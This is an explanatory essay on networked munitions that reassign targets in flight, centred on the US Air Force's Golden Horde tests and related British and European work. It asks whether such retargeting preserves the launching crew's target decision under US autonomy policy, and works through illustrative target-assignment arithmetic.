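# Whether networked munitions that change targets in flight preserve the launching crew's target decision

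## Target decisions before and after a weapon is released

A networked collaborative weapon is a bomb or missile that exchanges data with other weapons in flight and adjusts its actions to theirs. Most guided weapons leave the aircraft with one target each and keep it until impact. Networked weapons can reassign targets among themselves in flight, so a bomb released against one radar may strike another. The US Air Force flight-tested experimental versions between December 2020 and May 2021 in a programme called Golden Horde. Such weapons bear on an old question in military law and policy about how much of the choice of target belongs to the people who release a weapon, and how much to others or to the weapon itself.

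### One strike, step by step

Suppose an enemy has parked a mobile air-defence radar beside a road, and an air force wants to destroy it before sending aircraft through the area. Long before any bomber takes off, a reconnaissance drone photographs the site and picks up the radar's emissions. Analysts compare the images and signals with what they know of the enemy's equipment, and conclude that the object is a working radar of a certain type, not a decoy or a civilian mast.

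Planners then prepare a proposal to strike the radar. They work out how much destroying it would help the campaign, what stands nearby, which weapon would destroy it without too much damage to the surroundings, and where on the site that weapon should hit. A commander with authority over such strikes approves the proposal, refuses it, or approves it with conditions, such as striking only at night or only with a small warhead. Staff officers assign the approved target to a specific aircraft and time, and someone loads the target data into the weapon.

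In a planned strike on a radar, the launching crew, meaning the people aboard the aircraft who release the weapon, are the last to make a decision. They decide whether the conditions for the strike still hold and whether to release the weapon. They may see the radar on their own sensors, or they may have only coordinates and a cue that the weapon is in range. If a bus has stopped next to the radar, they can hold fire and bring the bomb home. They rarely choose the radar from among the possible targets, because planners and a commander did that hours or days earlier. When an aircraft instead waits over a battlefield for targets to appear, its crew may do much of the identifying themselves, with a few minutes' notice.

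Outsiders can check only part of this outline against current US procedure. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without releasing it, and the only edition now public dates from 2018, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A chapter on the future of targeting in the revised doctrine describes an expected shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". However, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

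Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, divides the human role more simply, into two layers. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the weapon. He applies this scheme to an imagined air-to-air missile that switches on its seeker after launch, looks for a target with a computer-vision algorithm, and cannot be overruled once launched. On his account, people have exercised judgment twice by the time the missile leaves the aircraft, and a person is accountable for the strike.

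That seems right, but it leaves open what the commander and the operator each judged. The commander may have authorised attacks on enemy fighters in general, while the operator had one particular fighter on the screen. If the missile then destroys a different fighter, the attack is within the commander's decision but arguably outside the operator's.

### Choosing, aiming, guiding and releasing

Military writers call the steps from detecting a target to attacking it the engagement sequence, or "kill chain". Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, traces the automation of parts of this sequence back to the Fido, an air-dropped torpedo that first saw combat in May 1943 and used underwater microphones to home in on German submarines. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how the US military then automated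 one function after another: finding and tracking possible targets, pointing them out to operators, ranking them, timing the shot, and steering the weapon at the end of its flight.

Everyday talk of "hitting a target" runs four separate acts together.

Choosing a target means deciding which object the force will attack, such as a radar rather than a bridge a mile away. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets US policy on the subject, uses "target selection" to mean identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement.

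The aim point is the spot on the target that the weapon should hit. If the target is a radar, a planner might prefer its antenna to its control cabin. Moving the aim point by a few metres can spare a neighbouring house without changing the target.

Guiding a weapon means steering it to the aim point, whether by satellite navigation, a seeker in the nose or a laser spot that someone holds on the target. A weapon can do all its own steering without any role in choosing the target.

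The crew releases a weapon at a particular moment, after which it may or may not be reachable.

In the radar strike, a commander approved the target, a planner picked the aim point, the crew released the bomb, and the bomb steered itself. "The crew bombed the radar" leaves out everything but the crew's part, though it is a fair summary for most purposes. The distinctions matter more when weapons make adjustments in flight. A bomb that corrects its path for wind changes only its guidance. A missile that shifts from the middle of a ship to the bridge has a new aim point. When two bombs trade radars on the way, each has a new target, even though the list of radars is the same.

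### What can happen after release

A bomb sent to coordinates steers by satellite navigation to a point on the ground and cannot detect whether its target is still there. The United States has used bombs and missiles of this type since the Gulf War of 1991. If the target is a mobile radar and the enemy has driven it away, the bomb hits empty ground or whatever now occupies the spot. The crew can therefore be confident about where the bomb will land, but much less confident about what it will hit if the target can move.

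Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. If a crew fires one at an enemy warship beyond the horizon, the missile flies to where the ship should be, switches on its seeker and homes in on what the seeker detects. The area the seeker can cover at that moment is its "acquisition basket". The Department of Defense treats such a missile as attacking a target that a person has selected, provided the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in the basket when the seeker comes on. The human choice therefore depends on how well the crew judges where the warship will be ten minutes later and what else might be near it. If a freighter sails into the basket, the missile may hit it instead, which the department's directive calls an "unintended engagement".

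People can also redirect a weapon that is already in the air. For example, if a cruise missile is flying toward the roadside radar and a drone shows that the radar has moved two miles north, a controller can send the missile new coordinates over a data link, which is a radio connection to the missile. The missile may strike a different object from the one it was released against, but a person made the change, possibly someone who was never aboard the launching aircraft. This requires a functioning link, and Work notes that a data link adds cost and gives the enemy something new to attack.

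Networked collaborative weapons can redirect one another. If four bombs are flying towards four radars and the enemy shoots down the one assigned to the most important radar, the remaining three can exchange data, and a bomb released against a minor radar can turn towards the important one. No person takes part in that exchange, although people may well have written the rule that produced it. Changing which weapon goes to which target after release is called reassignment. Work expected that weapons sharing target information and coordinating after launch would confuse defences and make up for losses, so planners could get the same result with fewer weapons.

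For as long as seekers have existed, weapons have sometimes struck objects that nobody aboard the aircraft had picked out. With homing missiles, this is a failure that crews try to prevent. Networked weapons are new because they are designed to switch from one target to another.

### The two categories in US policy

US policy classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. A specific target group is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator."

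In Work's account, a person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target or target group before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it. One of his examples of an autonomous weapon is the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s. It flew along a bearing towards an enemy ship's estimated position. If it detected nothing there, it began a radar search of the whole area that the ship could have reached at full speed since launch. The crew had a particular ship in mind. The missile seems to differ from the lock-on-after-launch missile above mostly in that it searched a wider area and so was more likely to find some other ship first.

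Most new autonomous weapon systems need the approval of three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attack, and systems that apply only certain non-lethal force. A purely semi-autonomous weapon goes through neither review. Horowitz places the first review after research, prototyping and initial experimentation. He also stresses that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". It does require both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

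The directive's glossary describes an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, which fits a pilot much better than a planner at a desk. Yet in the radar strike, the planners proposed the target and the commander approved it. The crew could be said to have selected the radar by accepting the assignment and releasing a bomb at it, but only in a weaker sense of "selected" than the ordinary one.

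The definitions may also be about to change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days and to review it every year. The Pentagon had not made a new version public by the end of September, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relays Washington Post reporting. The 2023 wording is therefore the one to use for now.

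### The question and three candidate answers

If a weapon works as designed but strikes a different object from the one in view at release, did the people who released it still decide on that target?

The object "in view" is the one the crew understood this weapon to be going towards, even if they could not see it and had only a grid reference. The phrase "works as designed" excludes malfunctions, such as a bomb with a broken fin that lands in the wrong field, where nobody supposes that the crew decided on the field. The difficult cases are those in which the weapon did what its makers and planners meant it to do, but the crew could not have said beforehand which object it would strike.

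Whether a switch in flight preserves the target decision also depends on who made that decision. If a commander chose all four radars and a planner wrote the rule for switching between them, the launching crew may have had little say over targets even before release. A later switch could then leave the commander's decision intact but send the weapon to a different radar from the one the crew thought they were attacking.

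Views differ on what a human decision to attack covers. One possible view is that each target requires its own decision. If a crew releases a bomb against the northern of two radars, their decision would then cover only that radar, and a person would have to make a new decision for the bomb to strike the southern one instead.

The crew's target decision might instead apply to a selected set of targets. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, guides itself over a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small munitions known as skeets. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack a vehicle. The crew choose the group of vehicles, but nobody chooses which vehicle each skeet attacks. On this view, the crew have decided to target every vehicle in the group.

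People might also decide on a target by fixing an area, a length of time and a kind of object. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers. Work reports that it could fly up to 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles, and destroy any object whose signature matched an entry in its library of approved targets. The Pentagon tested it successfully but never fielded it. A crew that released one would have known the box, the limit on the search and the contents of the library. They would not have needed to know of any particular launcher, and on this view their decision would still cover whichever one the weapon found.

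## How Golden Horde weapons worked and what the flight tests showed

In 2019 the US Air Force picked Golden Horde as one of three "Vanguard" programmes, high-priority prototypes that it hoped either to field or to abandon quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which ran the work, had been designing a new modular weapon called Grey Wolf in slow, successive stages. Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, challenged the laboratory's engineers to move faster, so they put the networking technology into the front of an existing bomb instead, according to SIGNAL Magazine's *Networked Munitions Take Flight*.

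### The bomb and its playbook

Golden Horde used an experimental version of Boeing's Small Diameter Bomb, which normally glides to one set of coordinates by satellite navigation. The experimental version also carries a radio that passes data between the bombs, a processor that runs the software coordinating them, and a seeker that detects GPS jammers, which are transmitters that drown out satellite-navigation signals. AFRL credits the seeker to Scientific Applications & Research Associates, the prime contractor, and the radio to L3Harris. The Georgia Tech Research Institute supplied the radio antenna, the processor and the algorithms.

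AFRL names no other sensor on the bombs. A seeker that finds jammers by their jamming would not detect a parked truck or a silent radar. If the tests included such targets, the bombs presumably relied on positions that someone had loaded or transmitted. Golden Horde was probably simpler in this respect than LOCAAS, a weapon designed to find missile launchers by comparing what it detected with a library of approved targets.

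The software uses what AFRL calls "play calling". A play is a preset group behaviour that the software switches on or off when certain conditions hold, and a mission's playbook is its collection of plays. AFRL's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum* compares this to American football, where coaches call a play from the sideline and the team may switch to another just before the ball is in motion if the first looks likely to fail. In Golden Horde, the software makes that switch instead of a person.

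AFRL has not published a playbook, but officials have described some of what the plays do. The Air Force wanted the weapons to regroup and reprioritise targets after losses, according to *AFRL plans Golden Horde networked collaborative weapons demo in 2020* (Host, 2020). Other plays would make several bombs hit at the same time, or steer them around a threat on the way to the target.

Sources disagree on whether Golden Horde counts as artificial intelligence. Colonel Garry Haase, who ran AFRL's munitions directorate, told Defense News that the programme was different from a weapon that makes independent decisions based on AI, but The War Zone's *Golden Horde Swarming Munitions Program Back On Target* described the aim as "artificial intelligence-driven systems". The disagreement seems to be mostly about the label. According to AFRL, engineers write the plays and test them in simulation, and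 the bombs choose among them in flight. The outcome can still be hard to predict because it depends on what the bombs detect and how many survive.

### From mission planning to impact

Most of the human input comes before take-off. Norma Taylor, the programme manager, told Defense News in 2020 that mission planners would load an engagement zone, the area where the bombs may attack, and the known targets inside it. If the planners suspected that the zone held other targets, they would also load priorities. A bomb that found a more important target inside the zone would then have "permission to change your assignment". The bombs also carry the playbook and preloaded rules, which cover what they may and may not do and what should happen if they find no acceptable option.

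Taylor expected pilots to find launching one of these bombs about the same as launching the ordinary version.

Planners supply the zone, the known targets, the priorities and the plays. After release, the bombs set up a radio network to share data. When a seeker detects something, the collaboration software on the bombs checks it against the preloaded rules and priorities, then works out which bomb should go to which target and, for some plays, when each should arrive. The software sends the new target location to the bomb's navigation system, which steers the bomb.

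Defense News gave the example of a pilot who fires four bombs at one target. In flight, one bomb detects a higher-priority target nearby. Without any action from the pilot, the software sends two of the four to the new target, and the other two continue to the original one.

People can also change the bombs' mission during the flight. Taylor described radioing the bombs "a new mission download" to switch them from the mission they were loaded with to another. She stressed that operators would still have to supply the rules on where the bombs may attack and what matters most, either before take-off or in an update. Haase thought the Air Force might one day also use its planned battle-management network to alert the bombs to changes in those rules.

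The Air Force calls these preloaded limits "rules of engagement", a narrower use of the phrase than usual. For soldiers, rules of engagement are orders on when, where and against whom they may use force, and applying them often takes judgment, for instance about whether a driver speeding towards a checkpoint is hostile or just frightened. For Golden Horde, AFRL (2021) defines them as "a set of constraints preloaded by a mission planner". Software can apply a constraint only if it can check it against data such as a position, a time, a sensor reading or a message from another bomb. A planner can load the boundary of a zone, but a rule against attacking troops who are surrendering would do nothing in a bomb whose seeker detects only jammers. People have to apply rules of that kind themselves, before release or through an update.

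### The flight tests

On 15 December 2020 an F-16 from the Air Force's 96th Test Wing released two of the bombs. They established a radio link, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. The software checked the jammer against the preloaded rules, determined that it was not the highest-priority target, and identified the two targets that ranked highest. AFRL reported that someone had loaded the wrong software, which kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system. Without updated target locations, both bombs hit a failsafe location instead of the two targets. A failsafe location is the preset point a weapon flies to when it receives no valid new target.

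Scott, in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, judged the flight only a partial success and blamed the communication between the two bombs. But according to AFRL, the bombs had already exchanged data and settled on two targets, and the failure occurred inside each bomb, between the part that picks targets and the part that steers. Steven Stockbridge, the programme's principal investigator, said the collaborative subsystems had performed well.

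The fallback did limit the damage. A software error prevented the two intended hits, but it did not send a bomb to an object that nobody had approved. This is only limited evidence of safety, since AFRL did not set out to test the fallback.

If the wrong software load had altered the zone or the priorities, the test might have ended differently. Scott also reported that the system "cannot violate" its rules of engagement, but this can be true only if the bombs carry the right software and rules.

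AFRL's team corrected the software and checked it in simulations connected to real weapon hardware. On 19 February 2021, an F-16D released four bombs near Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. This time the bombs identified a pop-up target (one first detected after release), followed the preloaded rules, assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. AFRL described the technology as responding to changes "without real-time human intervention". Official photographs showed four puffs of smoke and dirt close together, but The War Zone cautioned that outsiders could not tell how successful the whole test had been.

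The last flight took place on 25 May 2021 at White Sands Missile Range, also in New Mexico. Two F-16s released six bombs at the same moment, four from one aircraft and two from the other. AFRL (2021) reported that the flight met all three of its objectives:

- The radio network grew to six bombs and a ground station.
- The ground station sent the bombs an update in flight, directing them to attack a new high-priority target.
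- Two bombs made a synchronised attack on a single location, while two others made synchronised attacks on two separate targets.

In the February flight, the bombs worked out their own target assignments after detecting something new, while in May they acted on an order from outside the group to attack a new target. Only the February flight comes close to retargeting without outside intervention, and AFRL has said less about that flight than about the May one.

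### What AFRL did not disclose

AFRL did not say who had approved the pop-up target in February. Taylor's description of the planning suggests that nobody needed to approve it individually, because planners could load priorities for targets they did not yet know about. But someone had presumably set up the target on the test range and knew what it was. The flight could therefore show that the software handled a new detection without showing how a commander would authorise attacks on unknown objects in a war.

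It is also unclear how the bombs recognised the target. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the Air Force did not discuss what the targets were. Given the bombs' seeker, the target may well have been a jammer switched on after release. If so, the bombs recognised it by its signal, which is much easier than telling a military truck from a civilian one.

AFRL reported that the bombs identified the pop-up target, followed the rules and then struck "multiple targets", but it did not say that the pop-up target was one of them. The bombs may have passed it over in February, as the software did in December with a jammer it had detected.

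AFRL also did not say whether the aircrew could see or stop a change of target. Its account of the May flight lists six bombs and a ground station on the radio network but does not mention the F-16s. This suggests, but does not prove, that the crews had no link to the bombs after release. AFRL did not say who composed the update from the ground station, or whether the station could have called off an attack.

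### The turn to simulation

The Air Force had begun to reconsider the programme before the first bomb flew. In September 2020 Chris Ristich, who directed its transformational capabilities office, told reporters that officials were weighing whether to put a single capability on a single weapon or make the technology a foundation for all future weapons, as Janes reported. Defence authorisers in Congress also proposed significant cuts to Golden Horde's funding for fiscal 2021, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Authorizers Propose Reductions in Air Force Request for Golden Horde*.

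AFRL had planned to put the same technology into Raytheon's Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, and to fly decoys and bombs together around 2022. By March 2021 it had cancelled both sets of flights. It turned instead to the Colosseum, a simulation environment in which engineers test software on virtual copies of weapons, then on real weapon hardware and small drones.

In January 2021, AFRL said that it did not intend to put the technology into the Small Diameter Bomb for operational use. In June, General Arnold Bunch, who led Air Force Materiel Command, agreed that the demonstrations had worked but said that the Air Force would not "immediately" make Golden Horde a programme of record, meaning one with its own place in the budget. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite Golden Horde Success, USAF Not Ready to Make Technology Program* quotes him as saying that parts of it might go into another weapon.

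That September the Air Force opened a series of virtual contests in the Colosseum. *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program* (Sprague, 2021) lists eight competitors: six companies, the Georgia Tech Research Institute and a team from AFRL. The plan was to hold a contest every quarter and let the winners fly their software on drones in 2022.

Accounts of how Golden Horde ended differ slightly. In November 2022 Kristen Baldwin, a senior Air Force science official, said the programme was "coming to closure". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that it would move in 2023 into Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a programme for uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. DefenseScoop's *AFRL’s Skyborg program gearing up for final software demonstration*, covering the same remarks, linked only Skyborg, another Vanguard programme, to the new aircraft.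 Baldwin's quoted words fit DefenseScoop's account better, since she said the lessons of Golden Horde were going into the Colosseum to help engineers design future weapons.

In November 2026, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that these uncrewed aircraft had flown together for the first time, using Shield AI's Hivemind software. They also carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Shield AI had competed in the Colosseum, but that is no evidence that the aircraft use any of the bombs' software. Unlike a bomb, an uncrewed aircraft can return without attacking anything.

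### Collaborative missiles in Britain and Europe

Britain has pursued a similar idea. Its Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds outside inventors for the Ministry of Defence, ran a competition for technologies that would let missiles share data and organise themselves within limits set by an operator. DASA's *It's Good for Missiles to Talk (Phase 2)* is more explicit than AFRL about stopping an attack: if non-combatants enter the area after launch, the missiles should be able to share that information so they can abort "under human operator authority".

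The same document requests ways to find mobile targets that have moved since launch, without updates from the launching aircraft or anyone else. It describes these targets as "authorised", so a person would have approved them, but the missiles would have to find them again unaided. It does not explain how an operator could order an abort if the missiles were out of contact.

DASA later funded six projects worth £1.4 million in total. Its *Hitting the mark* describes one of them, from General Dynamics UK, as a way for missiles to "propose new engagement plans" in flight. A proposal normally needs someone to accept it, but DASA does not say who that would be.

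The European missile maker MBDA is developing Orchestrike, software that coordinates missiles fired together. In July 2024 the company announced that its SPEAR cruise missile would be the first to use it. An MBDA spokesman suggested to Airforce Technology (2024) that the missiles could change targets as late as about 20 seconds before impact. That would leave very little time to examine a new target. In its announcement, carried in ASDNews' *Orchestrike* (2024), MBDA promised to keep "a human operator in the loop", which could mean that the pilot approves each change or only that the pilot can cancel one. These are the manufacturer's claims, and the demonstration MBDA planned for that month was in a simulator.

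More recent British work has concentrated on connecting people to weapons. In March 2026 the UK government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) tested a new messaging standard in Texas. The standard is meant to help commanders coordinate surveillance, targeting and weapons across systems from drones to missiles. Dstl reported that a single operator controlled multiple systems in the trial. Making it easier for one person to direct many weapons is a different aim from having the weapons reassign targets among themselves.

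### Why the Air Force calls the bombs semi-autonomous

The Air Force maintains that Golden Horde weapons are semi-autonomous. One of its two reasons, which AFRL gave in January 2021, is that they obey predefined rules of engagement and use only approved plays. This reason describes limits on the weapons' behaviour but doesn't address who selects the targets.

The later fact sheet states that the weapons will attack only targets, or specific target groups, that a human operator has already chosen during mission planning. Most of this follows the Pentagon directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, but AFRL added the reference to mission planning. This means the targets are chosen on the ground before take-off, so the operator may be a planner who never boards the aircraft.

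Sprague wrote that the weapons can operate "without direct human control" but engage only what a human operator has already selected. That condition is clearly met for known targets whose coordinates a planner has loaded. For a pop-up target, it depends on whether loading a zone and a set of priorities counts as selecting a "specific target group", and AFRL has not explained how it interprets that phrase.

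## What can change in flight, and which inputs came from people

In one test, Golden Horde's bombs flew to a failsafe location that people had picked in advance. In another, they found and recognised a pop-up target themselves. The word "retargeting" can cover both, so working through an invented strike helps show who supplied each piece of information.

### Three weapons and three targets

Planners want to destroy an air-defence radar (A), a missile launcher (B) and a radio mast (C), which they value at 10, 6 and 3. A crew releases three weapons, sending weapon 1 to A, weapon 2 to B and weapon 3 to C.

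The weapons carry a rule for sharing out targets. Each weapon takes one target, no two take the same one, and the total value of the targets covered is as large as possible. While all three weapons are flying, the total is 19 whichever weapon takes which target, so none needs to switch targets.

Now the enemy shoots down weapon 1. The remaining two can cover A and B for a total of 16, A and C for 13, or B and C for 9. The rule selects A and B and drops C.

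However, the rule does not determine which weapon goes to which target. Weapon 3 could leave C for A while weapon 2 stays on B, or weapon 2 could move to A and weapon 3 to B. The total is 16 either way. Suppose the software breaks ties by redirecting as few weapons as possible. Weapon 3, which the crew released against a radio mast, then turns towards A and hits a radar. If the enemy had shot down weapon 3 instead, the same two targets would each have had a weapon, and neither weapon would have changed course.

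Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem, and their versions usually allow for misses. The standard statement in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) needs a list of targets, a value for each, the number of weapons of each type, and the chance that each type of weapon hits each target. If all the weapons are alike, the software tries to maximise the sum, over all targets, of

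value × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

where p is the chance that one weapon hits and n is the number of weapons sent at that target. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them hits, assuming that one weapon's miss makes another's no more likely.

This version lets more than one weapon attack the same target, which can change the targets as well as the pairings. A second weapon sent at A adds 10 × p × (1 − p), because it is useful only if the other one misses. Sending it at B instead adds 6 × p, so the second weapon adds more at A whenever p is below 0.4. If p is 0.3, two weapons on A have an expected value of 5.1, against 4.8 for one weapon on each target. The planners' values are unchanged, but B is now left unattacked because of an estimate of how often the weapon hits, which an engineer may have made from test data without knowing about B.

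The same paper describes a version that also counts the cost of the weapons fired. This version usually produces a range of plans that destroy more at a higher cost, rather than a single best plan, so someone has to decide how much a target is worth in weapons.

### Five changes and five inputs

A target decision contains several pieces of information, and they can come from different places:

- Identity is which particular object to attack, such as the radar at the north end of the valley.
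- Description is the type of object that the weapons may attack.
- Value is how much an object counts in the assignment rule.
- Location is where the object is.
- Classification is the finding that a particular object fits the description.

The table shows who supplies each of these for five possible changes after release. In all five, A, B and C stay where the planners located them. D is a pop-up target of A's type, and E is an object of a type that nobody approved.

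| Change in flight | Identity | Description | Value | Location | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weapons swap A and B | People | People | People | People | People |
| The weapons drop C or re-rank the named targets | People | People | People, though software may adjust it | People | People |
| A weapon strikes D | Software | People | People, by type | Sensors | Software |
| A weapon strikes E | Software | Nobody, or software | Software | Sensors | Software |
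| A weapon flies to a failsafe location or aborts | No target | No target | No target | People, if there is a preset point | No target |

Software can swap named targets between weapons in flight. Suppose all three weapons survive, but weapon 1 has lost height and has only a 50% chance of hitting A or C. It still has a 90% chance of hitting B, and the other two weapons have a 90% chance of hitting every target. If each weapon keeps its original target, the expected value is 13.1. If weapons 1 and 2 trade targets, it rises to 17.1. The software has supplied only the pairing, because people had already chosen, valued and identified both targets.

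Which weapon hits which target can still matter. If weapon 2 carries a larger warhead and target A stands beside a house, a swap that sends weapon 2 to A puts the house at greater risk, even though A was always on the list. Planners can guard against this by preloading a rule that keeps large warheads away from A.

An early concept for Golden Horde kept a person in this step. *The Air Force Wants to Unleash a Robotic Golden Horde on Adversaries*, from DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, described three missiles flying at one target. If the first destroyed it, the other two would check a list of alternate targets supplied by people, work out which they could reach, and recommend new targets to human controllers, who could approve or refuse them.

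**Dropping or re-ranking named targets.** When the rule drops C, no new object comes under attack. The planners might still object, for instance if they had promised a helicopter crew that the mast would be down by noon, because a value of 3 can't represent that promise.

Re-ranking gives software more influence, because the software can change the values themselves. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), a paper on assigning interceptors to targets, uses two measures of a target's importance. One is its basic priority, and the other reflects the situation, such as how close the target is to something the interceptors are defending. The software can reconsider the assignments at set moments during the flight. Suppose a similar system raises C's value from 3 to 12 when the mast starts transmitting. Two weapons would then cover A and C for a total of 22, and B would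 be dropped, although the planners had rated it at twice the value of C. Someone presumably wrote the rule behind that increase, but may not have had this mast or this launcher in mind.

In an older Air Force thesis, *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search*, Gillen (2001) simulated small munitions that search for targets and signal one another for help. Each munition ranked targets by its own remaining fuel, the target's priority, the distance, how fast it was closing on the target, and how many others had already engaged it. Only the priority reflects how much the target matters. Dunkel (2002) built on this work in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* and noted that flight time seemed to dominate Gillen's rule. What happened to a target could therefore depend more on which munition still had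 fuel than on the priority a person had given it.

**Striking a new object that fits the description.** The planners have also programmed the weapons to treat any radar of A's type in the valley as a valid target worth 10. With weapon 1 gone, weapon 3 is heading for A and weapon 2 for B when their sensors detect D, a new object that fits this description. Covering A and D is worth 20, while any pair that includes B is worth 16, so weapon 2 switches from B to D.

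The weapon has switched from a target that people had named to D, an object that nobody has looked at. The planners decided that such radars were worth more than launchers, but they did not decide that D was such a radar or that it was there.

In the May 2021 test, by contrast, AFRL sent the bombs a new target from a ground station. If a controller sends the weapons D's coordinates, a person has supplied D's identity and location, and probably its classification too. The weapons then only have to determine which of them should go. A crew watching from the aircraft might see the same turn in either case.

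**Striking an object outside any approved description.** Suppose a command vehicle, E, is parked near D, and the planners loaded no description that covers command vehicles. To target E, the software would have to classify command vehicles as worth attacking, assign E a value and recognise it. AFRL has described no test in which a bomb did this. According to AFRL, the preloaded rules identify the acceptable options, so E should be excluded.

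A weapon might also hit E because it mistook E for a radar. In that case, people supplied a description and the software applied it badly. The damage is the same as in a deliberate strike, but better recognition would prevent only the mistake. Preventing the deliberate strike requires a limit on what the software may choose.

**Diverting or aborting.** If the weapons find no acceptable option, they follow whatever instruction the planners loaded for that case. The software determines only that no valid target remains. If it is wrong, a real target usually survives. The danger is that a family could have camped at the preset divert point after the planners chose it. A bomb that steers only by coordinates would not detect them.

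### Listed and described sets

A, B and C form a listed set because people named each one before release. The radars of A's type in the valley form a described set because people specified only the type and the place. A listed set cannot gain members in flight, whereas a described set contains whatever the weapons find, which might be one radar, a dozen or none.

Official language often doesn't distinguish between authorising particular objects and authorising a class of objects. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, Kott (2018) forecast that between 2035 and 2050 some munitions would divide "multiple authorized targets" among themselves and pursue them. The phrase would fit whether a commander had authorised three named objects or every radar in a valley.

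The distinction is clearest for targets that don't move. If B drives away after release, the planners have still named it, but a weapon that searches for it relies on software to identify which launcher on the ground is B. The software could easily pick another launcher of the same model. The missiles sought in the British competition, which would have to find authorised targets again after they had moved, would raise this problem.

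A description can also be so narrow that it works almost like a name. If good intelligence shows that the enemy has exactly one radar of A's type and that it is somewhere in the valley, a weapon set to attack that type is looking for one known object. The planners know which radar they mean, though not exactly where it is. If the intelligence is wrong and there are two radars, or one radar and a convincing decoy, the weapon could attack an object the planners didn't mean.

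### How sure the software has to be

In the example, the rule gave D its full value of 10 as soon as the sensors reported a match. A more careful rule would multiply the 10 by the software's confidence that D is a radar. Since B is worth 6, weapon 2 would leave B for D whenever that confidence was above 60%. At 65% confidence, it would go to D despite a 35% chance that D was something else.

The threshold is as low as 60% because the rule has no penalty for hitting a false target, apart from the lost chance to hit B. Suppose the planners subtract 10 points for a false target, the same number a real radar earns. The software would then choose D only if its confidence were above 80%. If they subtract 100 points, the threshold rises to just over 96%. People set the penalty by judging how bad a mistaken attack would be, and that choice can matter as much as the value of a radar in determining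 whether D is attacked. AFRL has not said whether its bombs used such a penalty.

Dunkel's simulations show that a scoring formula can help determine how many targets munitions attack, even if it specifies no particular target. He tuned his munitions' weights using two measures. One was a formula that gave two points for a hit on a high-priority target and one for a hit on a low-priority target, and subtracted one for a hit on a non-target. Hits counted even if the target had already been destroyed, and the munitions tended to concentrate on a single valuable object. Dunkel concluded that the formula was a poor choice and replaced it with a count of attacks on false targets. He corrected some of the attack calculations at the same time, so the scoring was only part of the problem.

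### Sharing reports can spread a mistake or catch one

Suppose four weapons pass an object that is not a radar, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for one. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one weapon doesn't change the chance that the others will make it.

If the group acts on any single report, it avoids the mistake only when all four weapons are right. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65.6%. The group therefore has a 34.4% chance of treating the object as a target, more than three times the 10% chance for one weapon.

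If the group acts only when at least three of the four weapons agree, the chance of a mistake falls sharply, to 0.37%. Exactly three weapons can be wrong in four ways, each with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, and all four can be wrong in one way, with a probability of 0.0001, for a total of 0.0037.

The stricter rule makes the group miss more real radars. If each weapon recognises a real radar 70% of the time, at least one of the four will recognise it in 99% of cases, but at least three will in only 65%. The group would then miss about a third of the radars it passed. Whoever sets the required number of votes is therefore deciding how many missed targets to accept in order to reduce false attacks.

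In Gillen's simulation, a munition that found an object sent the others its location and type, but the type was the munition's own identification and might be wrong, so the others could fly to a place with no real target. An earlier RAND study in favour of cooperation missed this problem because, as Gillen points out, its simulated battlefield had no civilian objects or clutter for the weapons to attack by mistake. He found that joint attacks helped to make up for weak warheads but not for a higher rate of false targets.

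Dunkel studied joint attack separately from joint identification. In his simulations, eight munitions worked alone, attacked objects that others had found, or took several looks at an object before attacking it. In his first runs, attacking objects found by others did not significantly increase the number of attacks on false targets. One possible reason is that, in his model, a munition called to another's target still had to recognise it independently. A Golden Horde bomb's seeker detects only jammers, so the bomb could not make that check on an object that emitted no signal.

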